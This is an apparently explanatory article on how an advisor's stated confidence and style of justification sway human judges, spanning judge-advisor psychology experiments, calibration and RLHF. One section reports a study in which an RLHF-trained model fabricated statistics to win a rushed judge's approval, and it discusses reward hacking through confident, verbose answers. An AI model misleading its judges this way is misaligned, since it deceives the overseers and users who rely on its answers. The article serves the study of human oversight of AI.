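# How Expressed Confidence and Justification Style Sway Human Judges of AI Recommendations

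## Advisors, judges and the training of AI on human approval

People often have to act on advice they cannot check. A patient can rarely test a diagnosis, and someone who asks a chatbot about tax law usually asks because they do not know the answer. They then judge the advice partly by other signs, such as how sure the advisor sounds and how good the explanation seems. Psychologists have run experiments on this habit for decades, at first with human advisors and more recently with AI. The habit also affects how AI systems behave, because developers train many of them on human ratings of their answers. Here, the judge is whoever decides whether to accept a recommendation, and the advisor is the person or AI system that makes it.

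In a case from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a human judge had three minutes and a long passage to consult when assessing a language model's answer to a question about open-access journals, which anyone can read free of charge. The question was whether redirecting funds would improve the publications or bring publishers more money. The model wrongly chose more money. It supported its answer with what looked like quotations, full of names, years and sums, including a gain of $25.8 million a year to the Australian economy. The judge approved, commenting, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." According to Wen and colleagues, the model had fabricated its statistical evidence. Even genuine figures of this kind would have had little bearing on the question, since a gain to a national economy need not reach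 publishers.

Carelessness seems an unlikely explanation, because the study gave its judges good reason to take care. Most of the 35 judges described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, and a correct verdict earned them $3 instead of $1.50. But they lacked time to study the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers call accepting wrong AI advice overreliance.

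### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists studied this situation in the laboratory long before chatbots. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, trace the method to work by Sniezek and Buckley in 1995. The judge first answers a question alone, such as the distance between two capital cities, then sees an advisor's answer, and finally gives a second answer, which may be the same as the first. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* lists other common questions, such as the year the Suez Canal opened and a stranger's weight from a photograph, and describes the later move from human advisors to AI ones.

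Some versions add a last step, ground-truth feedback, in which the judge learns whether the advice was right. *General method*, a chapter of an Oxford thesis on advice-taking, describes a task that can run with or without this feedback. Two boxes of dots appear for 300 milliseconds. The participant marks on a bar which box held more dots, with marks further from the middle showing greater confidence. They then read an advisor's opinion and mark the bar again. On feedback trials, the correct box reappears. A computer generates all the advice, so an experimenter can fix how often an advisor is right and change only how the advisor sounds, which is a large part of the design's appeal.

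To measure how far the advice moved the judge, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) give a worked example in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*. The judge starts at 150, the advisor says 163, and the judge settles on 155. The judge has moved 5 of the 13 points toward the advisor's answer, so the weight on the advice is 5/13, or 0.38. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it completely. The final answer is therefore a weighted average of the advice (38 percent) and the judge's first opinion (62 percent).

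The weight of advice shows how far a judge moved, but not whether moving was wise. Moving halfway is sensible if judge and advisor are equally good and make independent errors, but the judge should move further if the advisor knows far more. Typical weights are near 0.3, according to *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022). An average can also mislead about what individuals do. Himmelstein and Budescu point out that weights tend to bunch at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between, so a mean of 0.3 could come from ten people of whom seven ignored the advice and three adopted it completely.

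A weight of 0 also does not prove that the advice had no effect. Schultze and colleagues found that when advice was close to the first answer, judges often kept their number but grew more confident in it. If the advice matches the first answer exactly, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined. For questions with only two possible answers, researchers instead record whether the judge changes answers or how far the judge's confidence shifts.

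As Bailey and colleagues define it, advice in these experiments can come from a person, a group or an algorithm, and the advisor does not have to argue for it. Often the advice is only a number. This differs from the opening case, because a chatbot's answer nearly always comes with a justification, meaning the reasons an advisor gives for a recommendation, whether or not they are sound.

### Calibration and discrimination

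Whether it is a mistake to trust a confident advisor depends on how well the advisor's confidence predicts accuracy, which can be measured in two ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the advisor is right. If a well-calibrated advisor claims to be 80 percent sure of each of a hundred answers, about eighty are correct. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

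Suppose two advisors each answer a hundred questions and get sixty right. The steady advisor claims to be 60 percent sure every time, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a judge tell right answers from wrong ones. The boastful advisor claims to be 99 percent sure of every right answer and 95 percent sure of every wrong one. These claims are badly calibrated, averaging about 97 percent when only 60 percent of the answers are correct, but they discriminate perfectly between right and wrong answers. A judge who knew the boastful advisor's habits could reject every answer below 99 percent and never go wrong, but one who meets this advisor only once and hears "95 percent" will probably believe a false answer.

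Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured both calibration and discrimination in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. For calibration, they sorted answers into bins by confidence and found the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin. They then averaged the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it, so that zero is the ideal score. For discrimination, they used the probability that a randomly picked correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

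They applied these measures to the language model's internal confidence, which is the probability it assigned to its chosen answer, and to the confidence of human readers, who saw only the model's explanation and estimated how likely the same answer was to be right. In a made-up example illustrating the method, the model picks a wrong answer with an internal confidence of 0.46, but its explanation doesn't convey that uncertainty, and the reader puts the chance that the answer is right at 0.95.

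### Evidence and cues

A judge can draw on evidence and cues. Evidence is something the judge can check, such as a quotation to look up in the passage, a sum to redo or a program to run. A cue is a feature that only tends to go along with truth, such as a firm tone or a long answer. Many cues are part of presentation style, which means the features of an answer that can change while its content and truth stay the same.

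If people who know more usually sound surer, then confidence is some evidence of accuracy, and a judge with nothing better should use it. Relying on a cue becomes a problem when its link to the truth weakens and the judge has no way to notice. Length seems to be such a cue. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised readers' confidence in an answer without improving their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

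Whether a sentence serves as evidence or as a cue depends on who is judging it. A statistic is evidence to someone with time to trace it. To someone with three minutes and a long passage, its mere presence is a cue that the writer has done the reading. Expertise matters too, because people without specialist knowledge have very little evidence of their own and rely almost entirely on cues. In the multiple-choice part of their study, Steyvers and colleagues also asked participants, few of whom had specialist knowledge, to answer the questions themselves after reading the model's explanation. Participants went along with the model 82 percent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right on 33 percent of those questions, while the model had been right on 39 percent.

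### How human approval trains a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer but nobody can write a formula for one. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early statement of the idea, assumes a human overseer who compares two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one, instead of the usual reward supplied by the environment.

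For a chatbot, the procedure that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out starts from a model that can already follow instructions. People read pairs of answers to the same question and choose one from each pair. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives every answer a score, and the gap between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer the first answer:

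probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The difference between two answers' scores gives the predicted chance that a person will prefer the higher-scoring one. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives about 73 percent, and a lead of 3 gives about 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores so that the answers people chose score higher than those they rejected. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most developers also subtract a penalty when the chatbot drifts too far from its original behavior.

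No one in this loop has to establish whether an answer is true. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often incorrect; it only has to be preferred to the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Wen and colleagues therefore distinguish between an answer's correctness, its approval by a human judge who is short of time, and its score from the reward model. The reward model is trained on the judges' approval, so it inherits their weaknesses and adds errors of its own.

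Reward hacking means gaining reward through errors in how it is assigned, without doing the task better. Wen and colleagues collect several examples from earlier work. A program playing a boat game went round in circles hitting the same target, because hits earned points. A summarising model trained on an automatic score learned to write summaries that scored well but were barely readable. These failures are obvious to anyone who looks at the results. Reward hacking is harder to spot when the reward is human approval, because the error may lie in the human judgement itself, and a developer who spot-checks a few answers may share it. Lambert gives the example of "verbose, confident-sounding responses" that score well without being more helpful, and thinks no version of RLHF can remove the problem entirely, because the score is always a learned stand-in for what people want.

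Developers now use verifiable rewards alongside RLHF at this stage of training, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs the code. The pressure to please human judges should therefore matter most on questions that a program cannot check, where the judges also have the least evidence.

### One advocate or two

Researchers who want to know how well people can oversee AI on such questions study two protocols. In one, consultancy, an AI or person argues for an assigned answer, which may be right or wrong, and a judge decides after hearing only that side. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, let the judge question the consultant over a fixed number of rounds and treat the setup as a simulation of the signal that raters provide in RLHF.

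Debate adds a second AI system that can object to the first one's answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for a human to judge directly. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one who said "the most useful true thing". One side's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. At each stage, the judge might have chosen the wrong destination for lack of a fact that the opponent had every reason to supply.

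The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and his co-authors support it with an argument from computer science, which they illustrate with the example of counting prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number and how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again picks out a false count, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. This reduces a count the judge could not check to the question of whether one number is prime, which the judge can test.

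That judge, however, is an algorithm, so a firm tone has no effect on it. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds for human judges is an empirical matter, and they worry that people may stick with what they already believe or fail to follow the argument. They hope that debaters will learn to convince judges by revealing subtle arguments rather than by "misleading salesmanship". Later experiments have had mixed results, and they usually change the game as well. In the original, the two sides choose their own answers and may agree, whereas experimenters normally make one side defend the false answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) also relaxed a rule that judges must vote against any debater caught in a lie.

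Research on advice and research on AI oversight developed separately, but both study a less informed judge evaluating an advisor whose presentation can vary independently of whether the advice is correct. In laboratory studies of advice, the experimenter controls the presentation, and it usually stays the same however the judge responds. Under RLHF, the judges' responses change the advisor. The reward model's scores reflect whatever swayed the judges, whether evidence or presentation, and training then pushes the advisor to produce more of it.

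## Why people give advice too little weight

Psychologists call it egocentric discounting when judges favour their own first opinion and give advice less weight than its accuracy deserves. To detect it, psychologists need a benchmark for how much weight the advice deserved.

### The best weight

Suppose that neither the judge nor the advisor tends to err in one particular direction, and that their errors are independent. Let w be the weight on the advice. The final answer is then (1 − w) times the first answer plus w times the advice, and its error variance (the average squared error) is

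error variance of final answer = (1 − w)² × judge's error variance + w² × advisor's error variance

Raising w shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The sum is smallest at the point where a tiny increase in w adds as much to one term as it takes from the other, which gives

best weight on advice = judge's error variance / (judge's error variance + advisor's error variance)

Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the same rule. If judge and advisor are equally accurate, the best weight for the advice is one half, which means simply averaging the two estimates.

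Suppose a judge's standard error (the square root of the variance, roughly the size of a typical miss) is 20 kilometres and an advisor's is 10. The variances are 400 and 100, so the best weight on the advice is 400/500, or 0.8. The final answer then has an error variance of 0.2² × 400 + 0.8² × 100 = 80, and a standard error of about 8.9. If the judge gives the advice a weight of only 0.3, the variance is 205 and the standard error is about 14.3. That is better than the judge's own 20, but worse than the 10 the judge would get by copying the advisor.

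Discounting advice from an equally accurate advisor reduces accuracy much less. If the judge and advisor each have a standard error of 20, averaging their estimates lowers it to 14.1, and giving the advice a weight of 0.3 lowers it to 15.2. A weight of 0.3 would be best only if the advisor's typical error were about 50 percent larger than the judge's.

### What judges do

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured how much weight judges gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. Judges could tell good advice from poor advice, but they discounted both. In *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, a chapter of the Oxford thesis that uses the dot task, Jaquiery reports that people in such studies typically give their own opinion 70 to 80 percent of the weight. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that judges formed opinions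 of advisors quickly, and that advisors lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one. They suggested that judges treat average advisors much like bad ones because the risk of bad advice matters more to them than the chance of good advice.

In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students to date 15 historical events, with a bonus for accuracy. For each event, a computer then showed them one estimate drawn at random from those of earlier students. The mean weight on the advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below one half. Yet the advisors were, if anything, slightly more accurate than the judges, with an average error of about 50 years compared with 56. Yaniv also used the true dates to calculate the best weight for each question, and these weights averaged 0.44.

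Still, the students lost little accuracy by underweighting the advice. It cut their average error from 56 years to 45. Giving it 0.17 more weight on every question would have cut the remaining error by only another 3 to 6 percent, a gain that Yaniv could not distinguish from chance. As the formula predicts, when judge and adviser are equally accurate, a weight of 0.3 already achieves 84 percent of the variance reduction from averaging the two estimates.

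That calculation assumes that the judge gives a weight of 0.3 every time, but people often don't. Soll and Larrick (2009) argued that people who revise an estimate mostly either choose one of the two numbers or average them. Bednarik and Schultze report that judges in Soll and Larrick's four experiments chose one number in close to half the cases, averaged in about a fifth, and used some other weight in the rest.

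Judges who give advice the same average weight can therefore lose different amounts of accuracy. Suppose again that judge and advisor both have a standard error of 20, and that the judge cannot tell who is closer on a given question. The judge ignores the advice on half the questions, adopts it on a tenth and splits the difference on the rest. The mean weight is 0.3, but the judge gains nothing from the second opinion on six questions in ten, and the overall standard error is about 17.9, compared with 15.2 if the judge had given the advice a weight of 0.3 on every question. Choosing one opinion can beat averaging when one person is much better and the judge can easily see who it is. In most other situations that Soll and Larrick modelled, averaging was more accurate.

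*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a 2026 meta-analysis by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, draws on more than 100,000 observations from 49 experiments. Overall, judges most often compromised between their own estimate and the advice, and fairly rarely adopted the advice in full. Results varied widely across experiments, however, and in some, judges declined the advice more often than they compromised.

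Bailey and colleagues combined 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found a mean weight of 0.39, somewhat above the 0.3 that earlier reviews treat as typical. They also found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished, so the true figure may be lower. The judge's age, gender and culture made no detectable difference. The weight did vary with how the experimenters described the advisor. It was 0.32 when the description suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice.

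Bailey and colleagues note that a weight of 48 percent is close to the 50 percent that averaging requires, and that discounting may therefore be less widespread than psychologists have thought. But 50 percent is the right weight only when the advisor is as accurate as the judge. A real expert should get more, and one whose typical error is half the judge's should get 80 percent. Judges may therefore lose the most accuracy when they discount the advisors they trust most.

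### Why judges favour their own opinion

Yaniv and Kleinberger argue that judges discount advice because they know the reasons for their own answer but usually not the advisor's, so their own answer seems better supported. If so, judges who know more should discount more, because they can think of more support for their answer. Yaniv found that the more accurate half of the students gave the advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the less accurate half. In another of the experiments, judges gave more weight to advice that pointed toward the true date than to advice that pointed away from it, although nobody had told them which was which, presumably because they could remember something that supported the better number.

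On this account, people should also discount advice less when the advisor gives reasons. *Some influences upon revisions of judgment*, a Durham thesis, reports an experiment in which participants overwhelmingly preferred advice with reasons to bare numbers but discounted both to the same extent. The reasons in that experiment may have been unconvincing, so this result alone cannot refute the theory. It does suggest that missing reasons only partly explain why people discount advice.

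Judges may also think they are more accurate than the advisor. Bednarik and Schultze's model shows how much judges would have to overrate themselves. Suppose the two are equally accurate, but the judge believes the advisor's error variance is three times their own. The judge will then give the advice a weight of 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, which is very close to what Yaniv observed. This means the judge believes the advisor's typical error is about 70 percent larger than their own.

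Yaniv objects that a general bias in one's own favour does not explain why people who know less give advice more weight, since the bias should affect them just as much. But this pattern does not seem to rule out such a bias, because people can overrate themselves on every question and still sense which ones they know more about.

*Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, a 2011 paper by Soll and Mannes, compared these two explanations and found neither adequate. Participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's estimates, even though they received identical feedback about past accuracy in both cases. According to Jaquiery, participants predicted how many points basketball teams scored per game, and even those whose advisors were more accurate than they were gave their own estimates more weight. Owning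 an estimate seems to increase the weight people give it, beyond the effect of any information about who has been right. Consistent with this, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that judges made better use of advice when they took another person's perspective.

Discounting advice may also be a sensible habit that only looks foolish in the laboratory. In everyday life, advisors sometimes lie, take less care than the judge would, or mean something different by "fairly sure". *Decision-making for a social world* argues on evolutionary grounds that our own minds work for our benefit, while other people may want to mislead us.

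Jaquiery used simulations to test whether discounting could evolve for such reasons. Each simulation ran for 100 generations of 1,000 agents. Each agent made 60 decisions, using a fixed weight to combine its own estimate with another agent's. More accurate agents had more offspring, which inherited their parent's weight with occasional small mutations. When advisors were honest and as able as the agents they advised, populations settled on weighting both estimates equally if the simulation ran long enough.

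Populations of agents evolved to put 70 to 80 percent of the weight on their own estimates when fewer than one piece of advice in a hundred was wildly misleading, even though most agents never received any misleading advice. Advice that was about 30 percent noisier than the agents' own estimates had a similar effect. Discounting evolved even among honest, equally able agents when half of them expressed confidence more strongly than the others and each agent interpreted advice using its own confidence scale.

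These results show that caution can be beneficial, but not that it is why people discount advice. Jaquiery's agents could not learn from feedback, tell one advisor from another or notice an absurd answer. People can do all of this to some degree. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) cites evidence that judges can tell very good advice from very bad without any information about its quality, and that feedback on past performance helps them further. Yaniv's students also had little reason to suspect deceit, since their advisors were earlier students answering the same questions. If caution explains their behaviour, it must be a habit too ingrained to drop when it is not needed.

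These explanations may all be partly true, but each assumes that the judge, however cautious, already has an opinion to fall back on.

### Difficulty and distance

Judges rely more on advice when they are unsure. In experiments that gave no hint of the advisor's quality, Bailey and colleagues found that judges gave advice a mean weight of 35 percent on questions with one correct answer, such as the number of coins in a jar. On uncertain or subjective questions, such as share-price forecasts, the mean weight was 55 percent, so the usual discounting disappeared. Part of the difference may arise because judges believe that agreement helps to settle what counts as a good answer to a subjective question. They may also feel that they know less about such questions than the advisor does.

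The distance between the advice and the first opinion matters too, though it matters more to some judges than to others. Yaniv ran an experiment in which a computer picked advice that was near, moderately far or very far from each judge's first answer, with average distances of 24, 50 and 94 years. The judges gave the advice these mean weights:

| Judges | Near advice | Intermediate advice | Far advice |
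|---|---|---|---|
| More knowledgeable half | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Less knowledgeable half | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

When advice is far from a judge's first answer, at least one of the two must be badly wrong. The knowledgeable judges tended to conclude that the advisor was wrong. They had some grounds for this, because their first answers were off by 35 years on average, compared with 64 for the less knowledgeable judges. The less knowledgeable judges hardly discounted the advice, and it reduced their average error by 27 percent, compared with 6 percent for the knowledgeable judges.

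When a judge's first answer is badly wrong, correct advice will be far from it, so a judge who discounts distant advice will give correct advice the least weight just when it would help the most. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky similarly found that judges shown two, four or eight opinions at once relied on those closest to their own and largely ignored the distant ones. Dropping outliers is a good policy if they are the opinions furthest from the group's consensus, but these judges dropped opinions for being far from their own.

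*The Bad Thing About Good Advice* points out that people are typically overconfident to begin with, and that agreement from an advisor can make them more so. The only effect of such advice may be to make a judge more attached to the first answer.

### Advice from algorithms

Experiments on whether people trust algorithms have produced seemingly opposite results. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants watch a statistical model, a human, both, or neither make forecasts, then asked them whether to tie their pay to the model's future forecasts or the human's. People who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst et al. called this algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported algorithm appreciation, in which people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than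 a person.

Both findings can be right, because Dietvorst and his co-authors showed people the model's mistakes, while Logg and her co-authors mostly asked about algorithms whose record people had not seen. If people expect an algorithm to be nearly perfect, a few visible errors may damage its reputation in a way that is hard to repair, as Yaniv and Kleinberger found with other advisors. More recent work tends to find appreciation. A study of advice from algorithms, and from humans and algorithms combined, found appreciation and no aversion. It was presented at the same 2026 symposium as the meta-analysis by Helmer and colleagues.

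But people who prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's may still prefer their own judgment to both. Yaniv describes an experiment by Lim and O'Connor (1995) in which people gave their own first forecast about twice the weight of a statistical one. Logg and her co-authors found that appreciation of algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly make forecasts gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

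### When the judge has no opinion

People discount advice even from algorithms, yet they also accept many wrong answers from AI. These findings probably differ because the two lines of research put people in different positions. Judges in a judge-advisor experiment have a first answer of their own to stick to, whereas people who consult a chatbot often have none. Similarly, participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues read the language model's explanation before giving any answer of their own, and they mostly went along with the model.

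*Decision-making for a social world* discusses an experiment in which Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel tested more directly how having an opinion affects the use of advice. Some judges saw a question about the calories in a food together with other people's estimates. Others, who were "blindfolded," saw only the estimates, so they could not form a view of their own. The blindfolded judges weighed the estimates more evenly and were more accurate, although they had less information. The results followed the same pattern in one of Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's studies of perspective-taking, where judges gave no first estimate, so an opinion can interfere even when it is not recorded.

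If a judge's standard error is 100 and the advisor's is 20, the formula gives a best weight for advice of 10,000/10,400, or 0.96. A judge who knows almost nothing should therefore adopt a competent advisor's answer nearly every time. This gives the best results on average, but it offers almost no protection when the advisor is wrong.

The same person can give advice too little weight in one case and too much in another. A lawyer might dismiss a chatbot's correct reading of a contract because it conflicts with her own, then believe its wrong answer about a drug dose. These experiments suggest, though none of them showed, that human judges overseeing AI will resist its correct arguments when they already hold a view and rely on it, right or wrong, when they don't.

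## Why a confident advisor is believed

A judge with no opinion on a question still has to decide whether to believe the advisor, and often has little to go on except how sure the advisor sounds. Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for treating an advisor's confidence as a sign of knowledge or accuracy. This rule of thumb is quick and often right, but it can be wrong.

The confidence heuristic is a habit of the judge. It differs from overconfidence, in which an advisor claims to be surer than their accuracy justifies, and it does no harm if the advisor is well calibrated. It also differs from a liking for certainty itself. Some people may dislike hearing "70 percent" because an open question makes them uncomfortable, and they would prefer a definite answer even from someone they thought ignorant. A judge who uses the confidence heuristic wants the right answer and treats confidence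 as a clue to who has it. Learning that a confident advisor is often wrong should therefore change that judge's mind, but it may do little for someone who just wants the matter settled.

### When confidence is informative

Thomas and McFadyen introduced the confidence heuristic in 1995 as pure game theory. Pulford, Colman and colleagues summarise and test it in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018). In the model, two people do best if they both choose the same good option, but one of them knows more about the options. They can talk, but they can't easily share what they know. The model assumes that people express confidence in proportion to how sure they are, and that listeners find confident statements more persuasive. Thomas and McFadyen proved that under these conditions the pair reliably reaches the option that is best for both.

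Suppose two hikers, Nadia and Tom, are following an unmarked path. At each fork, Nadia picks the right way 90 percent of the time and Tom 60 percent, and their errors are independent. They will disagree at 42 percent of forks, and when they do, Nadia will be right six times out of seven. If Nadia is always the surer one and they follow her, they take the right path 90 percent of the time. That falls to 75 percent if they toss a coin whenever they disagree, and to 60 percent if Tom bluffs and wins every argument. But both want to take the right path, so neither has a reason to bluff, and they can therefore rely on Nadia's confidence.

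Pulford and colleagues tested this with pairs of students. In the first experiment, both partners looked at the same nine photographs of suspects, and each had a computer-made likeness of the culprit that the other could not see. One partner's likeness closely resembled one of the suspects, while the other's resembled none of them. After talking for up to two minutes, each partner wrote down a choice. They earned 40p each if both chose the culprit, 20p each if they agreed on an innocent person, and nothing if they disagreed.

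In a pilot study, people working alone from the poor likenesses picked the culprit 7 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. After they talked to a better-informed partner, that rose to 60 percent. People with good likenesses were also swayed somewhat, picking the culprit 73 percent of the time alone but 66 percent after hearing from a partner who knew less.

The second experiment used an easier task, judging which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. The pair settled on the better-informed partner's answer in 86 percent of trials and on the other partner's in 8 percent. In a third experiment, some pairs could communicate only by instant message, and the better-informed partner prevailed just as often, so text apparently conveys confidence about as well as a face and a voice. Much of the signal seems to be who proposes an answer first. Better-informed partners went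 first in 73 percent of trials, and people who often went first tended to get their way whether their evidence was strong or weak. When people had weak evidence, those with more dominant personalities were also more persuasive, so the heuristic can favour the wrong person.

These experiments varied what people knew, not how confident they sounded, so they can't isolate the effect of confidence. Someone whose likeness matched none of the nine faces had good reason to defer to almost anyone. Partners in the first experiment also compared ears and hairstyles, so they had evidence to go on besides tone. Pulford and colleagues suggest that people rely on confidence most when they find it hard to put their reasons into words, as when judging the sizes of shapes. When someone can demonstrate the right answer, a good argument can persuade even if it's made without much confidence.

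### When interests conflict

The theory applies only when the parties want the same thing. A used-car dealer may say with great confidence that a car will last another five years, but Pulford and colleagues expect the customer to be unmoved, because the dealer profits from the sale whether or not it does.

A later experiment suggests that people are less guarded than this. *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions* (Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman, 2025) used the same shapes but changed the payoffs. If both partners chose the right shape, they earned 30 points each. If only one did, that person earned 60 and the other earned 0 or 10. A better-informed player could therefore double their winnings by misleading the other. All players knew the payoffs and knew that their partner might be better or worse informed.

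Better-informed players opened with the right answer in 63 percent of trials and with a lie in 6 percent. In the remaining 31 percent, they waited for the other player to suggest something first. Waiting can mislead because a player who holds back seems unsure, so the other player may stick to a bad guess even after hearing the truth.

The less informed players accepted truth and lies at almost the same rate. They wrote down the right answer 80 percent of the time when the better-informed player opened with the truth and kept to it, and the wrong answer 81 percent of the time when that player opened with a lie and kept to it, though consistent lying happened in only about fifty trials. Knowing about the conflict of interest made some less informed players more suspicious, but much of that suspicion fell on honest players, whose correct answers they rejected one time in five.

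### What the word "certain" is worth

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim in the light of new evidence, shows how much an advisor's confidence should move a judge. Suppose an advisor is right 60 percent of the time, and says "certain" with 80 percent of the right answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Out of a hundred answers, 60 are right, and 48 of those come with the word "certain". Of the 40 wrong answers, 12 do. The judge therefore hears "certain" sixty times, and on 48 of those occasions the answer is right:

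chance that a "certain" answer is right = (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8

The answers given without the word "certain" are informative too, because only 12 of those forty (30 percent) are right. On yes-or-no questions, a judge who knew this could accept every "certain" answer, reverse the rest, and be right 76 times out of 100, compared with the advisor's 60.

Now suppose the advisor learns that people act on advice more readily when the advisor says "certain", and starts to say it every time. The advisor knows no more than before, so a "certain" answer is now right 60 percent of the time. A judge who has not noticed the change still takes the word to mean 80 percent, which is 20 points too high. This judge also accepts all 100 answers instead of 60, and decides correctly 60 times instead of 76.

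The word "certain" is informative when an advisor uses it at different rates for right and wrong answers. An advisor who says it with half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones gives the judge no more information than one who says it every time.

Exaggeration also harms honest advisors. Suppose half of a large group of equally able advisors say "certain" every time, and the other half use the word as the first advisor originally did. A "certain" answer from an unknown member is then right 67.5 percent of the time. A judge who knows this will trust the honest members too little when they say "certain", while one who doesn't will trust the exaggerators too much.

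### Two stock advisors

The judge in the example goes wrong by assuming that confidence still means what it used to. To find out whether people read too much into confidence, an experimenter has to vary it separately from knowledge. Price and Stone did this in three experiments, reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004). College students evaluated two fictional financial advisors, who each estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. The moderate advisor was reasonably well calibrated, while the extreme advisor was overconfident.

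Students tended to prefer the extreme advisor in all three experiments. According to Wake Forest University (2001), where Stone worked, the advisors assessed 24 stocks, and two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one.

The students' reasons suggest that they used the confidence heuristic rather than simply liking bold statements. In the second and third experiments, the advisors' confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought the advisors were. In the third, it also affected how many "categorically correct" judgments the students thought the advisors had made. A judgment is categorically correct if it falls on the right side of 50 percent, for example by giving a stock that later rises a better than even chance of rising. Both impressions were related to which advisor the students preferred.

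But confidence does not change how many of an advisor's judgments are categorically correct. Suppose two advisors both call the direction correctly for 18 of the 24 stocks, but one always claims to be 75 percent sure and the other 95 percent. The bolder advisor's probabilities are less accurate. A common measure of accuracy is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the advisor was right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and the cautious advisor scores 0.19 and the bold one 0.23.

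Price and Stone asked which advisor people preferred, not whose advice they would follow. Research on judges and advisors suggests that confidence affects both. Pulford and colleagues cite an experiment in which Van Swol and Sniezek (2005) compared five possible influences on whether a judge adopted an expert's answer: the advisor's confidence, the advisor's accuracy, the judge's trust, any earlier relationship between the two, and the judge's power to set the advisor's pay. Judges adopted the advice more often when they trusted the advisor more and when the advisor was more confident. When Van Swol and Sniezek considered all five influences together, only the advisor's confidence predicted adoption.

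Trust may still matter. If confidence is part of what makes a judge trust an advisor, the two overlap, and a statistical analysis that looks for the best predictor may keep one and drop the other. This part of the evidence is also correlational, so the confident advisors may have differed from the others in some way that nobody measured. Still, accuracy was one of the five, and it did not predict whose advice judges took. Pulford and colleagues cite work by Bloomfield and others (1996) that found a similar pattern in groups, where the most confident member had a disproportionate influence even when wrong.

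### Unsure of the outcome, or unsure of oneself

Honest experts often have to admit uncertainty, so if people simply disliked it, these experts would lose out to anyone willing to bluff. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, Gaertig and Simmons tested whether people dislike uncertain advice (*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, 2018). Participants received advice about an uncertain event, such as a sports match, and made a forecast. They then rated the advice or, in some studies, chose between two advisors.

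Gaertig and Simmons separated two things that "uncertain" can mean. An advisor may be assured or hesitant in manner, and either kind may treat the outcome as settled or as open. These made-up forecasts show the four combinations:

| Advisor's manner | Outcome treated as settled | Outcome treated as open |
|---|---|---|
| Assured | "The home side will win." | "The home side has a 70 percent chance of winning." |
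| Hesitant | "I'm not sure, but I think the home side will win." | "I'm not sure, but I'd give the home side a 70 percent chance." |

Participants gave lower ratings to advisors who said they were "not sure", as the confidence heuristic predicts. They did not mark advisors down for expressing uncertainty about the outcome, whether as a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one result was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisors, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* notes one exception, that people disliked it when an otherwise confident advisor added "probably". The word may sound more like personal doubt than a measured estimate of the odds.

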